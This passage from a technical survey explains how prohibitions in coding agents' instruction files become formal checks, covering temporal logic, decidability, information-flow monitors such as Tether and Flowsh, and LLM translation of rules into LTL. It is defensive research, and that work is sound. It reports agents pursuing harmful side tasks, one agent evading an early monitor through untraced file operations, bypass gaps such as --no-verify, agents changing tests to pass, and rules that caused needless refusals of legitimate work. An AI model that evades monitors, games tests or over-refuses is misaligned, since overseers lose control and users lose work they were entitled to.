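The simplest substitute is a syntactic proxy, such as "no file outside the account module may call `deleteUser`". A program can check this exactly by parsing the code. But the rule would miss an agent that deletes accounts with a database command or by removing files, and it would block a call that does ask for confirmation. Pérez-Acle measured how often a ban blocks safe programs, using an artificial setting where the forbidden operation has only one name. Banning every program that contained the operation let no unsafe program through, but the share of safe programs that passed fell from 71.9% to 47.3% as the programs grew from three states to five.

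Over-approximation follows every path through the code that might lead to a deletion and rejects the code unless each path includes a confirmation. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) similarly describes scripts by a set of effects that must include everything any run could do. If "delete user data" is not in the set, the script cannot delete user data. The set may also include effects that never occur, so the check rejects some harmless code. A script that builds its database commands from text at run time could send almost any command, so a cautious analysis has to assume that it might delete everything.

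The harness could instead run the code in isolation, on a copy of the database with invented users, and check for deletions. Tether also uses isolated execution, for Rule 5. This method catches deletions that a proxy would miss, however the code is written, but only under the inputs and conditions tested. The job that waits 30 days would pass unless the test moved the clock forward.

A time limit makes the question decidable for any given input, since the harness can run the code until the limit. Pérez-Acle proves that no always-correct checker can be much faster than this in the worst case. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so any answer that leaves the program enough time to act is wrong.

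The harness could also require proof-carrying code, which in this case would come with a proof that every deletion follows a confirmation. Hamlen and colleagues point out that this makes the question decidable, because the checker judges the code and proof together instead of the code alone. *Agents as Software* (2026) mentions harnesses in which agents only generate code, which runs after formal verification. This approach requires writing the proof and defining "user data" and "confirmation" precisely enough to prove anything about them.

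Some safe code will also have no proof that the checker accepts. For any checker that never certifies unsafe code, Pérez-Acle constructs a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and does the forbidden thing if it finds one. A certificate would make the program unsafe, so none exists, the search never succeeds, and the program is safe.

Restricting the language can remove the need for checking. If the agent has to write in a language whose only instruction for deleting user data asks the user first, every program it writes obeys Rule 6. The property is then trivial in Rice's sense, even if the language allows endless loops. But the agent can't use existing libraries that delete data in other ways, and someone has to build the language and make sure it has no other way to delete user data. For a large existing product such as VS Code, that would probably take more work than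 the rule is worth.

### Whether all the rules can be kept at once

Even if a program can compute every label, the rules may contradict each other. A set of rules is satisfiable if at least one trace obeys all of them. Prohibitions like the six rules always are, because an agent that does nothing obeys them. Conflicts arise when a file also requires something. Suppose a developer adds "always run `npm run compile` before finishing" to a file that contains Rule 1:

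G ¬compile ∧ G(finish → O compile) ∧ F finish.

No trace satisfies this formula. Without F finish, an agent could satisfy the other two parts by never finishing, and a gate that enforced them would keep the agent looping until someone intervened.

In propositional temporal logic, where every label is either true or false, a program can always decide whether a formula is satisfiable. The problem is PSPACE-complete, and the known methods can take time exponential in the length of the formula, though they are often much faster in practice. *LTLf Satisfiability Checking* (2014) speeds up the search for finite traces by using solvers for ordinary propositional logic.

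Rules about data are harder to check. *Linear Temporal Logic Modulo Theories over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (Geatti, Gianola and Gigante, 2022) studies formulas that can compare numbers, such as G(x > 5) ∧ F(x < 0). This formula is unsatisfiable because x can't always exceed 5 and also fall below 0. Formulas that can also compare a variable's value with its value at the next step can describe counters and encode planning problems that no program can decide in general. For suitable kinds of data, a procedure can still find a trace that satisfies the formula whenever one exists, but it may run forever when none does.

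Quantifying over objects such as files and users can cause problems even when a rule concerns only a single step. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can decide, for every formula about objects and their relations, whether some finite collection of objects satisfies it.

Restricting the formulas can make the problem decidable again. *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (Artale, Mazzullo and Ozaki, 2022) shows that it is decidable for some classes of formulas, including those with only one variable, though the memory needed can grow exponentially with the formula's length. *Decidable Fragments of LTLf Modulo Theories (Extended Version)* (Geatti, Gianola and colleagues, 2023) identifies a "finite memory" condition on formulas under which its search always ends. Ray finds a similar boundary for gates, where whether a policy is trivial is undecidable if the policy can use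 two counters that go down as well as up, but decidable for a class of policies that covers spending caps and revoked access.

Real conflicts may be much easier than the worst case. *Sort-Stratified Semantics for Temporal Conflict Detection in ODRL Policies* (2026) tests 72 possible conflicts between rules about when people may use data. Three automatic solvers together settled all of them. But the researchers wrote the problems themselves, so the result doesn't show how hard the conflicts in instruction files are.

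A monitor avoids this difficulty because it doesn't search for a trace. It already has one, and only has to evaluate the formula on it. Take the rule that no file may enter a commit unless it has passed a credential scan since its last edit:

G ∀f (commit(f) → (¬edit(f) S scan_ok(f))).

If the project has 200 files, the monitor can keep one bit for each file and update it at every step, as it does for Rule 2. A run of 1,000 steps takes 200,000 updates. A rule about pairs of files would take 40 million, because there are 40,000 ordered pairs. The number of updates rises quickly with the number of variables in the rule, but the evaluation always ends.

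Simple gates are very fast. *NOMOS* (2026) compiles written policies into gates, which took an average of 3 microseconds per decision on 1,801 recorded tool calls. The alternative in the same study called a language model for each decision.

The evaluation is guaranteed to finish only if a program can compute each label in finite time and each quantifier ranges over a finite set. A scan that always finishes meets the first condition, and the 200 files meet the second. The label `unsafe_delete` in Rule 6 implicitly quantifies over every input a user might ever type, and the code may run forever on any one of those inputs.

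## Information that must never leave

Rule 5 forbids the contents of data/servers.csv from reaching an outside host, but it lets the agent read the file and upload harmless reports. Zheng and colleagues found a similar rule in a developer's instruction file: "Data read from .env must not reach the network" (a .env file usually holds passwords and keys). Such rules are hard to check because, as Schneider argued, whether information got out depends partly on what the agent would have sent if the file had contained something else.

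### Two runs that differ only in the secret

Three small programs each read the inventory and then send one number to an outside host. In this simplified example, the inventory lists either 40 or 50 servers, and the trace records only what a program reads and sends.

| Program | Sends if there are 40 servers | Sends if there are 50 servers |
|---|---|---|
| A counts the servers | 40 | 50 |
| B always sends 40 | 40 | 40 |
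| C always sends 50 | 50 | 50 |

A reveals the server count, while B and C reveal nothing. But A has the same trace as B when there are 40 servers, and the same trace as C when there are 50. Any set of allowed traces that permits B and C must therefore include both traces of A, so it permits A too. This means Rule 5 can't be expressed as a set of allowed traces, so it isn't a property in Alpern and Schneider's sense and can't be a safety property.

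*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) extends the theory to cover such requirements. The paper treats a system as the set T of all traces it can produce. A system has an ordinary property P if T ⊆ P, which we can check one trace at a time. A hyperproperty H is a set of sets of traces, and a system has it if T ∈ H, so whether it holds depends on the whole set of traces.

One hyperproperty is non-interference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982. In their version, removing every command by users with a high security clearance must change nothing that users with a low clearance observe. A version for Rule 5 compares pairs of runs. If two runs start the same except for the contents of the inventory, outside hosts must receive the same messages in both. LTL can't express this because its formulas describe one trace at a time. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues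 (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, present HyperLTL, which adds quantifiers over traces. In that style, the requirement is

∀π ∀π′ (same_start(π, π′) → G same_sent(π, π′)).

Two finite runs of Program A, one that sends 40 and one that sends 50, together show that it breaks this requirement. Nothing later in either run can undo the violation. Clarkson and Schneider call such a requirement a 2-safety hyperproperty. They prove that one can check it as an ordinary safety property of two copies of the system running side by side.

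A harness could apply this idea by running a script twice in isolation, once with the real inventory and once with an invented one. If the script has no other source of variation, such as the clock, any difference in what it tries to send must come from the inventory. Identical messages don't prove that the script never leaks inventory data, because a third inventory might produce different ones.

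The method doesn't work for a language model that picks its words at random, because two runs would differ even with the same inventory. One can instead require that the set of possible messages doesn't depend on the secret. But Clarkson and Schneider show that such requirements are not safety hyperproperties. No finite collection of partial runs can prove a violation, because an unobserved run might produce the missing message.

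Blocking can even cause a leak. In an example from the same paper, a program randomly outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit. Both 0 and 1 are possible whatever the secret is, so the program meets the requirement. But if blocking removes every run in which the output differs from the secret, the output always reveals the secret. Removing runs therefore breaks this hyperproperty, although it can never break a safety property.

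### Searching for the secret text

A simpler approach is to search outgoing messages for text from the inventory. This catches an agent that uploads the file unchanged, even under another name. It fails if the agent first compresses or encodes the file, which changes the bytes, or describes the contents in its own words ("about forty machines, most of them in Frankfurt"). The search also raises false alarms. If the inventory contains the word "localhost", for example, the search flags harmless reports that contain the same word.

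A model can compare meanings instead of strings, but it must be given something to compare a message with. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a checker that receives the outgoing text together with the private records that may have influenced it, so it can look for paraphrases, selective deletions and coded references. The checker answers only SAFE or BLOCKED, because an explanation could reveal something about the records. Ordinary code, not the model, tracks where the data has been to determine which records may have influenced the text.

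### A stricter rule about labels

Tracking alone can enforce a rule that doesn't depend on the data's contents. The harness marks the inventory as sensitive, passes the mark on whenever data moves, and blocks anything that carries it from being sent. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) formalized this approach. Labels are ordered by how restrictive they are, written ⊑, so Public ⊑ Sensitive. Any two labels have a join, the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. A file made from a Public file and a Sensitive one gets their join, which is Sensitive.

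With two labels, a monitor needs one bit for each file. Let s(f, i) be 1 if file f is Sensitive after step i. At the start, only the inventory's bit is 1. If step i replaces file f with a copy of file g, then

s(f, i) = s(g, i−1),

and otherwise the bit stays the same. Rule 5 becomes

G ∀f (upload(f) → ¬sensitive(f)).

This is a safety property, because every violation ends with an identifiable upload. Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent information flow actually enforce a policy of this kind, which implies that no information flows but is not equivalent to it. The policy is stricter, so it also forbids some harmless runs, possibly including one in which a program opens the inventory and then sends "hello".

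The implication holds only if the labels follow every route information can take. A program can copy a secret, but a secret can also influence what the program does. Suppose a script uploads one of two public files, depending on how many servers the inventory lists. Neither file contains anything from the inventory, but the choice of file reveals something about the number of servers. A tracker can cover this case by treating everything a program does after opening the inventory as sensitive, which is an over-approximation.

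### The same upload, allowed and then refused

*Tether*, which Sistla and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in November 2026, tracks labels through arbitrary shell commands. It runs each command rather than trying to predict its effects. The command runs in a disposable layer over the file system, where it can read the real files but its changes go to a scratch area. As the command runs, Tether records its system calls, which are requests to the operating system, such as to open a file. A local proxy holds each outgoing network request until the monitor has checked it.

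Tether infers a sequence of abstract actions from these records. The 11 kinds of action include reading a file, copying one, and uploading one to a host. The monitor checks each action against the policy and updates the labels. If the monitor allows every action, Tether commits the changes to the real file system. Otherwise, Tether discards them.

The labels let Tether tell apart the two identical upload commands in the earlier example:

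| Command | Inferred action | Report's label before | Verdict | Report's label after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Upload the status report | Upload to api.github.com | Public | Allowed | Public |
| 2. Copy the inventory over the report | Copy | Public | Allowed | Sensitive |
| 3. Upload the status report | Upload to api.github.com | Sensitive | Refused | Sensitive |

If the agent had copied the inventory to a temporary file and then into the report, the label would have moved with it both times, and the same rule would have blocked the upload.

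A temporal rule over past events needs a separate pattern for each sequence of copying methods. Sistla and colleagues show this with Dogwood, a policy language from Amazon that uses temporal logic. If there are m ways to copy a file, covering chains of up to k copies takes m + m² + … + mᵏ patterns. With three ways to copy and chains of up to four copies, the rule needs 120 patterns, and a chain of five still gets through. A simpler rule could forbid uploading any file written after the agent read the inventory, but it would also block a status report copied from a public template.

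Tether can't track how a program uses the data it reads, so if a process reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as a copy of the first, even if none of the written data came from the first.

### Policies and proofs in Lean

Sistla and colleagues write policies in a small language inside Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. A simplified rule for the example allows an upload only if the file's label is at most Public. The monitor executes the same definition that the theorems are about, so there is no translation step that could introduce an error.

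Some of the theorems hold for every policy in the language. If one rule denies an action, adding a more permissive rule can't cancel the denial, and the order of the rules makes no difference. A refused action leaves all labels unchanged.

Other theorems are about the policy used in the experiments, which has 24 rules and four levels of confidentiality (Public, Internal, Sensitive and Secret). Sistla and colleagues proved seven invariants for it. One is that Secret data never reaches a host outside the local network, and Sensitive data reaches only local hosts and the application's own services, such as its database. Another is that the agent can't gain administrator rights after seeing Sensitive, Secret or untrusted data. The other five concern access to Secret data, edits to protected files, and lists of forbidden and permitted hosts.

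The proofs use induction on the number of actions, so they cover runs of any length. A language model wrote them and Lean checked them. If the model made a mistake, the proof would fail rather than establish a false theorem. The theorem about data leaving defines "reaches" without using labels, so it shows that the labels work rather than just restating the rules. But it applies to sequences of abstract actions, and doesn't show that these match what a real command did.

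### Results, and the runs left out

Sistla and colleagues used recorded agent runs from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest (system administration) and LinuxArena (software engineering). In the benign runs an agent did only its main task, and in the adversarial runs it also pursued a harmful side task. They replayed the recordings through Tether and Auto Mode, a check in Claude Code that asks a model (here Claude Sonnet 5) to review each action. They ran Auto Mode with its default rules and again with Tether's policy in its instructions.

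| Monitor | MonitoringBenchHonest: adversarial runs caught | Benign runs blocked | LinuxArena: adversarial runs caught | Benign runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 (2.3%) | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| Auto Mode, default | 173 of 199 | 77 of 218 (35.3%) | 142 of 145 | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) |
| Auto Mode with the policy | 164 of 199 | 32 of 218 (14.7%) | 143 of 145 | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |

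Tether missed no attacks, but on LinuxArena, Auto Mode with the policy blocked a third as many benign runs and missed two adversarial ones. Neither version of Auto Mode detected attacks hidden inside scripts, whose behaviour doesn't show in the command line.

Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 50 came from unrequested edits to protected files and seven from contact with undeclared hosts. A user might want to know about those 57. The other 17 result directly from tracking by system calls. A command that searches every file on the machine also opens the secret ones, so Tether treats them as read by the agent and blocks later actions.

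Tether's false alarm rate across the two benchmarks combined was 4.7%. At that rate, if one run in 1,000 were adversarial, only about 2% of blocked runs would be adversarial. The false alarm rate may be higher in new projects, because Sistla and colleagues refined the policy on benchmark traces until it stopped blocking too many benign ones. They set the labels and permitted hosts for each run from the main task's description, without using the side tasks.

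All these figures cover only "in scope" runs, in which Tether could trace and model every action. Sistla and colleagues dropped runs they couldn't replay or whose outside services they couldn't imitate, and didn't report how many they dropped. Among the runs they could replay, two groups were out of scope.

No monitor based on data flow can judge the first group of runs, because judging them requires understanding content. For example, an agent that adds malicious code to a file it is allowed to edit breaks no rule about where data may go. This group made up 28.2% of the runs on MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% on LinuxArena. The other group made up a further 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, and used databases or background processes, whose inner workings Tether doesn't model.

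The paper does not make clear whether these are shares of all replayable runs or only of those outside the main evaluation. If they are shares of all replayable runs, the main results cover at most 35.5% of those runs on the first benchmark and 6.4% on the second. Either way, the 100% catch rate applies only to attacks that Tether can model, and the rate for all attacks is unknown.

Tether can intercept the second group with a policy that forbids databases and background processes. But the 36.3% and 71.5% are interception rates and don't measure whether the verdicts were correct. A lot of legitimate work also needs a running server. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar shell from Microsoft that ends all background processes when a command finishes. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, 21 of the shell's 267 runs failed for that reason.

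### What the guarantee depends on

The theorems guarantee that Sensitive data won't reach an outside host if Tether infers the right actions, the starting labels are right, and the trusted components work.

The first condition failed during development. Sistla and colleagues had an agent try to get around the monitor, and it succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version. Tether's tracing missed some actions, such as certain ways of giving a file a second name. A proof about abstract actions can't reveal such a gap, because the missing action never appears in the sequence. After repairs, the agent's success rate fell to zero by the third version. The test excluded any action that a model judged to be out of scope, so it didn't cover the channels that Tether doesn't trace. Sistla and colleagues also tested the tracing on randomly generated chains of file operations, comparing the labels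 that Tether inferred with the correct ones.

The user chooses the starting labels, and the theorems hold even if the labels are badly chosen. By default, the policy assigns the label Internal to the file where Linux stores users' password hashes. It lets Internal data go to any host the task permits, which by default is every host. Uploading that file would therefore not violate any of the seven invariants.

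Labels also have to survive from one run to the next. In the example, the second command turns the status report into a copy of the inventory. If the monitor then restarts and sets labels by file name alone, it will label the report Public again. Kim and colleagues point out that neither Tether's paper nor ActPlane's explains how labels persist across sessions. Flowsh stores each label with its file, so the label survives a restart.

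The trusted components include the operating system's kernel, the tracing software, the network proxy, the program that infers actions, and Lean. A flaw in any of them could let data out without violating a theorem. ActPlane, which tracks labels inside the kernel, also depends on the kernel being sound, and its threat model excludes side channels, such as the timing of an action. Sistla and colleagues state that Tether doesn't precisely guarantee non-interference, because it observes only one run at a time.

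### Uploading a report after reading the inventory

Rule 5 lets the agent check the inventory and then upload a harmless report, but label tracking can block that upload. In the three-command example, the inventory moves between files without entering the model's context, which is the text the model has in front of it. Suppose instead that the agent runs a script that reads the inventory and prints "all servers respond". That line enters the context, so Tether labels the context Sensitive, and no later action lowers that label. Because the full policy checks the context's label as well as the file's, it then blocks every upload to an outside host, including the unchanged report from the first command. Once any output from the inventory has entered the context, the policy is close to the blanket ban G(read_inventory → G ¬send).

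This caution is needed because a model can include anything it has read in anything it writes. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes improving on the assumption that a model's output carries the labels of all its inputs as an open challenge. Over a long run, this assumption leads to "label explosion", where everything ends up with every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests replacing fixed labels with estimates of how much an output reveals about each input. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes another method, which finds the messages that influenced a reply and regenerates the reply from those alone, so a status report that the inventory didn't influence could be labeled Public.

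Neither idea helps if the report has to include whether the check passed. The message "All servers respond" depends on the inventory, so non-interference forbids sending it. Someone has to decide that this much information may leave, a step called declassification. Tether has no action for declassification, though Sistla and colleagues say one would be easy to add.

Flowsh asks the user to approve some actions. Kim and colleagues tested it on 17 office tasks, such as planning a week from messages and a calendar, with three runs of each. An idealised approver refused every action that an attack had influenced and allowed the rest. With this approver, Flowsh completed 88.2% of the runs and needed 1.2 approvals per completed task. A sandbox that permitted everything the approver allowed completed 96.1% but needed 6.7 approvals per completed task. With no approver, Flowsh's completion rate fell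 to 58.8%. Real approvers are less careful than the idealised one. Kim and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users accept about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests.

These completion rates are for a weaker rule than Rule 5. In the tests, Flowsh let confidential data go to any host if no untrusted data had influenced the command. Rule 5 has no such exception, and Kim and colleagues say that removing the exception may mean more approval requests and fewer tasks completed without a user.

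## Translating an English prohibition into a check

Sistla and colleagues wrote Tether's policy in a purpose-built language. Most developers have only an English sentence in an instruction file, which a person or a model has to turn into a check. This takes seven steps: find the rule, define its scope, name the forbidden event in terms the harness can observe, state the exceptions, choose a pattern, write the check, and test it on examples that should pass and others that should fail.

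### Rule 3, step by step

Finding the rule takes care because one sentence can hold several rules, and some of them may only be advice. For example, in the line "Never commit secrets or tokens, and prefer short commit messages", only the first half is a prohibition, and it amounts to Rule 3. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 extract 1,759 rules from the contributor documentation of 12 open-source projects. They kept 823 that were mandatory, within a contributor's control, and checkable by a program. Voria and colleagues started with instructions already chosen for being concrete and got usable scripts for 62.9% of them.

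Rule 3 applies to commits, not the working tree, but the developer next has to decide which part of a commit to check. A Git commit records the whole project, including unchanged files, so checking all of it would attribute to the agent a password that a person committed years ago. It is fairer to check only the commit message and the lines the commit adds.

A harness can only observe text, so the forbidden event has to be defined as text it can search for. Many services issue keys in a fixed format, which the harness can match. It can also read the project's .env file and search for the exact values in it, which would catch even "sunshine42" if the developer keeps the password there. It should skip very short values, since a search for the port number 5432 would flag a lot of harmless code. The event is then "an added line or the message contains a string in a listed format, or a long value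 from .env". This is narrower than the English rule, which also covers passwords that match no listed format and aren't in .env.

The harness also has to detect the commit. Searching the agent's command for `git commit` misses commits made by a script. Git can run its own hook before each commit, but the `--no-verify` option skips it. A harness can scan before every commit it detects, then scan all new commits again before it lets the agent push them to a shared server.

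The main exception is for fake keys, such as the sample access key in Amazon's documentation, which has the right format but grants no access. A list of exact permitted strings is safer than exempting the whole tests folder, as long as the agent can't edit the list. Exempting the folder would be simple, but an agent could then commit a real key there.

The pattern is absence over the whole run, G(commit → ¬cred_in_commit), and choosing it takes far less time than the steps before it. The check itself is also short:

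```
def check(commit):
    if commit is None:
        return "not applicable"
    for text in commit.added_lines + [commit.message]:
        for found in find_credentials(text):
            if found not in permitted_examples:
                return "violated"
    return "satisfied"
```

Most of the work is inside `find_credentials`, which searches for the formats and values listed above. Dang and colleagues build their checks in a similar way. A precondition selects what the rule applies to, such as each commit, and a postcondition judges each item selected. They test every check on three invented cases: one that obeys the rule, one that breaks it, and one to which it doesn't apply. Rule 3 needs a few more:

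| Test case | Right answer | The check's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a made-up key in a listed format | Violated | Violated |
| Quotes such a key only in the commit message | Violated | Violated |
| Removes a line that contains an old key | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Adds code that reads the key from an environment variable | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Adds a sample key from the permitted list | Satisfied | Satisfied |
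| Runs the tests and commits nothing | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Adds a made-up key split over two lines | Violated | Satisfied |
| Adds the password "sunshine42", which is not in .env | Violated | Satisfied |

The third case tests that the check ignores removed lines, since otherwise it would block the commit that cleans up a leak. The last two cases show gaps in the check. Joining neighbouring lines before the search would close one. The other has no easy fix, and deleting its test would only hide the gap from the next reviewer.

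Gaps like these are common. Dang and colleagues class 64% of their generated checks as approximations of the rule. Two software engineers reviewed 150 of the checks and accepted 87.2%. If that sample was typical, at least half of all the checks were approximations that a reviewer would accept.

### A form with room for exceptions

The rule "Never commit secrets" leaves out which sample keys are permitted and what the agent should do instead. *AGENTGUARD* (Dai and Wang, 2027) writes each prohibition in five fields. The table shows the paper's example, in which an agent might change a test instead of fixing a bug, followed by Rule 3 in the same form.

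| Field | Dai and Wang's example | Rule 3 |
|---|---|---|
| When | The task is to fix source code, and a test exposes the bug | The agent is about to commit |
| DoNot | Change the test to get past the failure | Include a credential in the added lines or the message |
| Unless | The task explicitly asks for a correction to the test | The string is on the list of permitted examples |
| Instead | Fix the code and run the test again | Read the value from an environment variable |
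| ApplyAt | While changing the project and validating the change | Before the commit takes effect |

Three of the fields go straight into a formula:

G((when ∧ ¬unless) → ¬do_not).

`ApplyAt` determines where to put the monitor. `Instead` is not part of the formula, but a hook can return it with the refusal so the agent has something to do next.

AgentGuard adds the relevant rules to the model's context but doesn't enforce them, so they are instructions in the sense used earlier. Dai and Wang derived 15 rules from 461 recorded failures and tested them on Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5, using 100 other tasks, each with one step meant to provoke misbehaviour. The share of runs with an abnormal action fell from 69.0% to 26.7%, and the share of fully successful runs rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. However, with the rules the agent needlessly refused or abandoned legitimate work in 19.3% of runs,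 which it never did without them. The reviewers could also see which runs had the rules, and this may have influenced their verdicts. The drop in abnormal actions is still large enough that a carefully structured written rule is probably worth having, although more than a quarter of runs with the rules had an abnormal action.

### How well models write the formulas

A developer who doesn't know temporal logic might ask a model to write the formula. Estimates of how often the formula is right range from under 10% to over 80%.

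*NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) trained a translator built on Flan-T5-XL, a three-billion-parameter model, and compared it with general models from 2024. Its requirements came from 13 fields, including aerospace and medical devices. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 1,475 formulas, most randomly generated and the rest rewritten from those, with four English descriptions of each. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) took 15 requirements from real software documents and had six models formalise each one five times. In the results below, every general model had a few worked examples in its prompt.

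| Study | Model | Correct formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Quansah and Bonnah | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 12.9% |
| | GPT-4o | 14.7% |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15.4% |
| | NeuroNL2LTL | 27.8% |
| Bayat and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 46.7% |
| | Mistral Medium | 53.5% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 59.4% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 66.8% |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.0% |
| Newcomb and Ochoa | GPT 5-mini | 63% |
| | Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 49B | 69% |
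| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73% |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 81% |
| | GPT 5.2 | 83% |

Newer models are surely part of the explanation, but it is unclear how large a part, because no model was run on more than one of the tests and the tests differ in at least four other ways.

One is the difficulty of the formulas. Bayat and colleagues included formulas with up to 80 operators and propositions. For each formula they built a Büchi automaton, a finite machine that accepts exactly the traces the formula allows, and success fell as the automaton grew. The length of the English description mattered much less. Newcomb and Ochoa likewise found that models did well when a requirement had a clear trigger, response and scope, even if it was long. The models were correct in all 30 attempts at a requirement that Newcomb and Ochoa had rated hard, which was to keep retrying a failed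 setup until one of several stopping conditions occurred.

The studies also marked translations differently. Quansah and Bonnah accepted a formula only if it allowed exactly the same traces as one reference formula, as did Bayat and colleagues. Newcomb and Ochoa judged by hand and accepted any formula that fitted the requirement. The translator in *LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026), running on the small open model Qwen2.5-14B, scored 50.0% on 36 difficult requirements under strict marking and 63.9% when other plausible readings counted. One of the requirements begins "Whenever a and b do not hold", which can mean that neither holds or that they don't both hold.

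The studies also handled propositions differently. Quansah and Bonnah gave the models a list of defined propositions, and when the general models failed, it was mostly because they used names that were not on the list. Bayat and colleagues used placeholders such as `prop_1` in their main test, which avoided the problem. When they replaced the placeholders with facts about a robot moving among coloured regions, Claude Opus 4.7 got only 48.4% right. Newcomb and Ochoa let each model invent its own propositions, so this error could not occur.

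Finally, the English may be wrong. Bayat and colleagues had models paraphrase their descriptions and inspected every paraphrase that no tested model had translated correctly. They rewrote 29.3% of the paraphrases, which raised average success by about ten percentage points. Since they inspected only failures, the corrections could hardly have lowered the scores.

None of these studies tested past operators such as "since", so they are weak evidence about how well a model would write the formula for Rule 2 in the form given earlier.

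### Short formulas and hard events

If success falls as formulas grow, prohibitions should be easy to translate. G ¬compile is about as short as a useful formula can be, and its automaton needs only one state. Bayat and colleagues included "prop_1 must never occur" and its translation, G ¬prop_1, among the worked examples in their prompt. In Newcomb and Ochoa's test, models got the simplest "always" requirement right 97% of the time.

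Even a short formula can forbid the wrong event. Andresel and colleagues correctly translated "requests will not be granted" as G ¬granted. When they reworded it as "no request shall be granted", their system produced G ¬request, which has the same correct pattern but forbids anyone to make a request.

Exceptions cause trouble too, even in a short rule. One of Newcomb and Ochoa's requirements permits a manual override except under two conditions, called EMCON and HERO. Models got it right in only 17% of attempts. A typical wrong answer, from GPT 5-mini, was in effect

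G((auto ∧ ¬emcon ∧ ¬hero) → X override_allowed).

In words, if the system is in automatic mode and neither condition holds, an override is allowed at the next step. But if EMCON holds, the left side of the implication is false, so the implication is true whether or not an override is allowed. The prohibition inside "except" therefore needs its own formula, such as G((emcon ∨ hero) → ¬override_allowed).

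Logical checks rarely catch mistakes like these. NeuroNL2LTL rejects any formula that no trace can satisfy or that every trace satisfies, yet 71.6% of its wrong formulas passed both tests. G ¬request would also pass. Andresel and colleagues' consistency checker caught it only because another requirement in the same set was that some request be made. Such a checker would find no conflict in an instruction file made up only of prohibitions, because an agent that does nothing satisfies all of them, including the mistranslated ones.

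So the low scores on large formulas matter little for most prohibitions. A developer can pick the absence pattern from Dwyer and colleagues' catalogue without help from a model. Defining `cred_in_commit` took most of the effort for Rule 3, and none of these studies tested that kind of task. Newcomb and Ochoa suggest giving the model ready-made propositions, which would make its task easier, but the developer would still have to name them.

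### Compiling a whole instruction file

Sharma's ContextCov, the source of the VS Code rules, has models write the checks directly, without temporal logic. It first reads the instruction file as a tree of headings, because a line such as "Use pytest" under the headings "Backend" and "Testing" applies only to backend tests. GPT-5.2 then rewrites each line as a sentence that includes this context and sorts each rule into one of four kinds. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 writes a check suited to that kind.

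| Kind of rule | Example from VS Code | How ContextCov checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Never use `npm run compile` | A wrapper named `npm` runs the check before the real program |
| Source code | No needless parentheses around a function's parameter | A search of the parsed code |
| Architecture | New workbench files go into one of four subfolders | A search of file paths and of which files import which |
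| Judgement | Do not use another component's storage keys only to change it | A model reads the change and may issue a warning |

The wrapper works because a shell looks for programs in a list of folders, and ContextCov puts its own folder first. It therefore catches `npm` even when a script calls it by name, which a filter on the agent's command text would miss. It doesn't catch a call that gives the program's full path. Sharma intends ContextCov for well-meaning agents that make mistakes, not for protection against attackers.

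ContextCov interprets ambiguous rules strictly. Given "Use pnpm" (a tool that installs JavaScript packages), it blocks the alternatives npm, yarn and bun throughout the project, even if the developer meant only one folder. Sharma argues that a developer will notice a wrongly blocked command and clarify the rule, but won't notice a missed violation. *TellOnce* describes the opposite policy, in which the system neither shows the agent a rule that stays ambiguous nor checks it.

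Sharma's argument is strong when a violation is serious and someone is available to undo a mistaken block. It is weaker for an agent working alone overnight in a folder that needs npm. The strict reading can also drop a qualification the developer wrote. VS Code's file forbids `npm run compile` "to compile TypeScript files", but Sharma's sample check blocks the command for any purpose, though the difference is probably harmless in this case.

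Sharma tested ContextCov on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 GitHub issues from 12 projects. The issues predate instruction files, so a model generated one for each project from its contribution guides, linter settings and automated tests. ContextCov turned the 12 files into 788 checks: 296 for commands, 241 for source code, 158 for architecture and 93 for judgement.

The checks flagged 5,435 possible violations in the projects' existing code. People examined a random sample of 384 and found that 82.81% were real. Because this percentage is calculated over flagged violations rather than checks, a check that fires often affects it far more than one that fires rarely, and a check that never fires doesn't affect it at all. Stored code also gives the command checks little to flag. Nobody measured how many violations the checks missed, so a check that was far too narrow could have gone unnoticed.

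In the main experiment, the agent OpenCode, running GPT-5.2, worked on each task under three conditions. In the first, it had only the instruction file. In the second, a critic model (Claude Opus 4.5) reviewed its work against the file. In the third, ContextCov's checks reported violations. In each of the last two conditions, the agent could revise its work up to five times.

| Condition | No violation in the final work | Tasks solved |
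|---|---|---|
| Instruction file alone | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| With a model critic | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| With ContextCov | 88.3% | 57.3% |

ContextCov's own checks decided what counted as a violation, so the agent in the last condition could keep revising until it passed the test that later scored it. The experiment shows that an agent can usually fix what a check reports, but it is weak evidence that the agent followed the developers' rules as a person would understand them. When the critic model judged the final work instead, it found no violations in 30.1% of the ContextCov results and 29.2% of the results with the file alone, so by that measure ContextCov made almost no difference.

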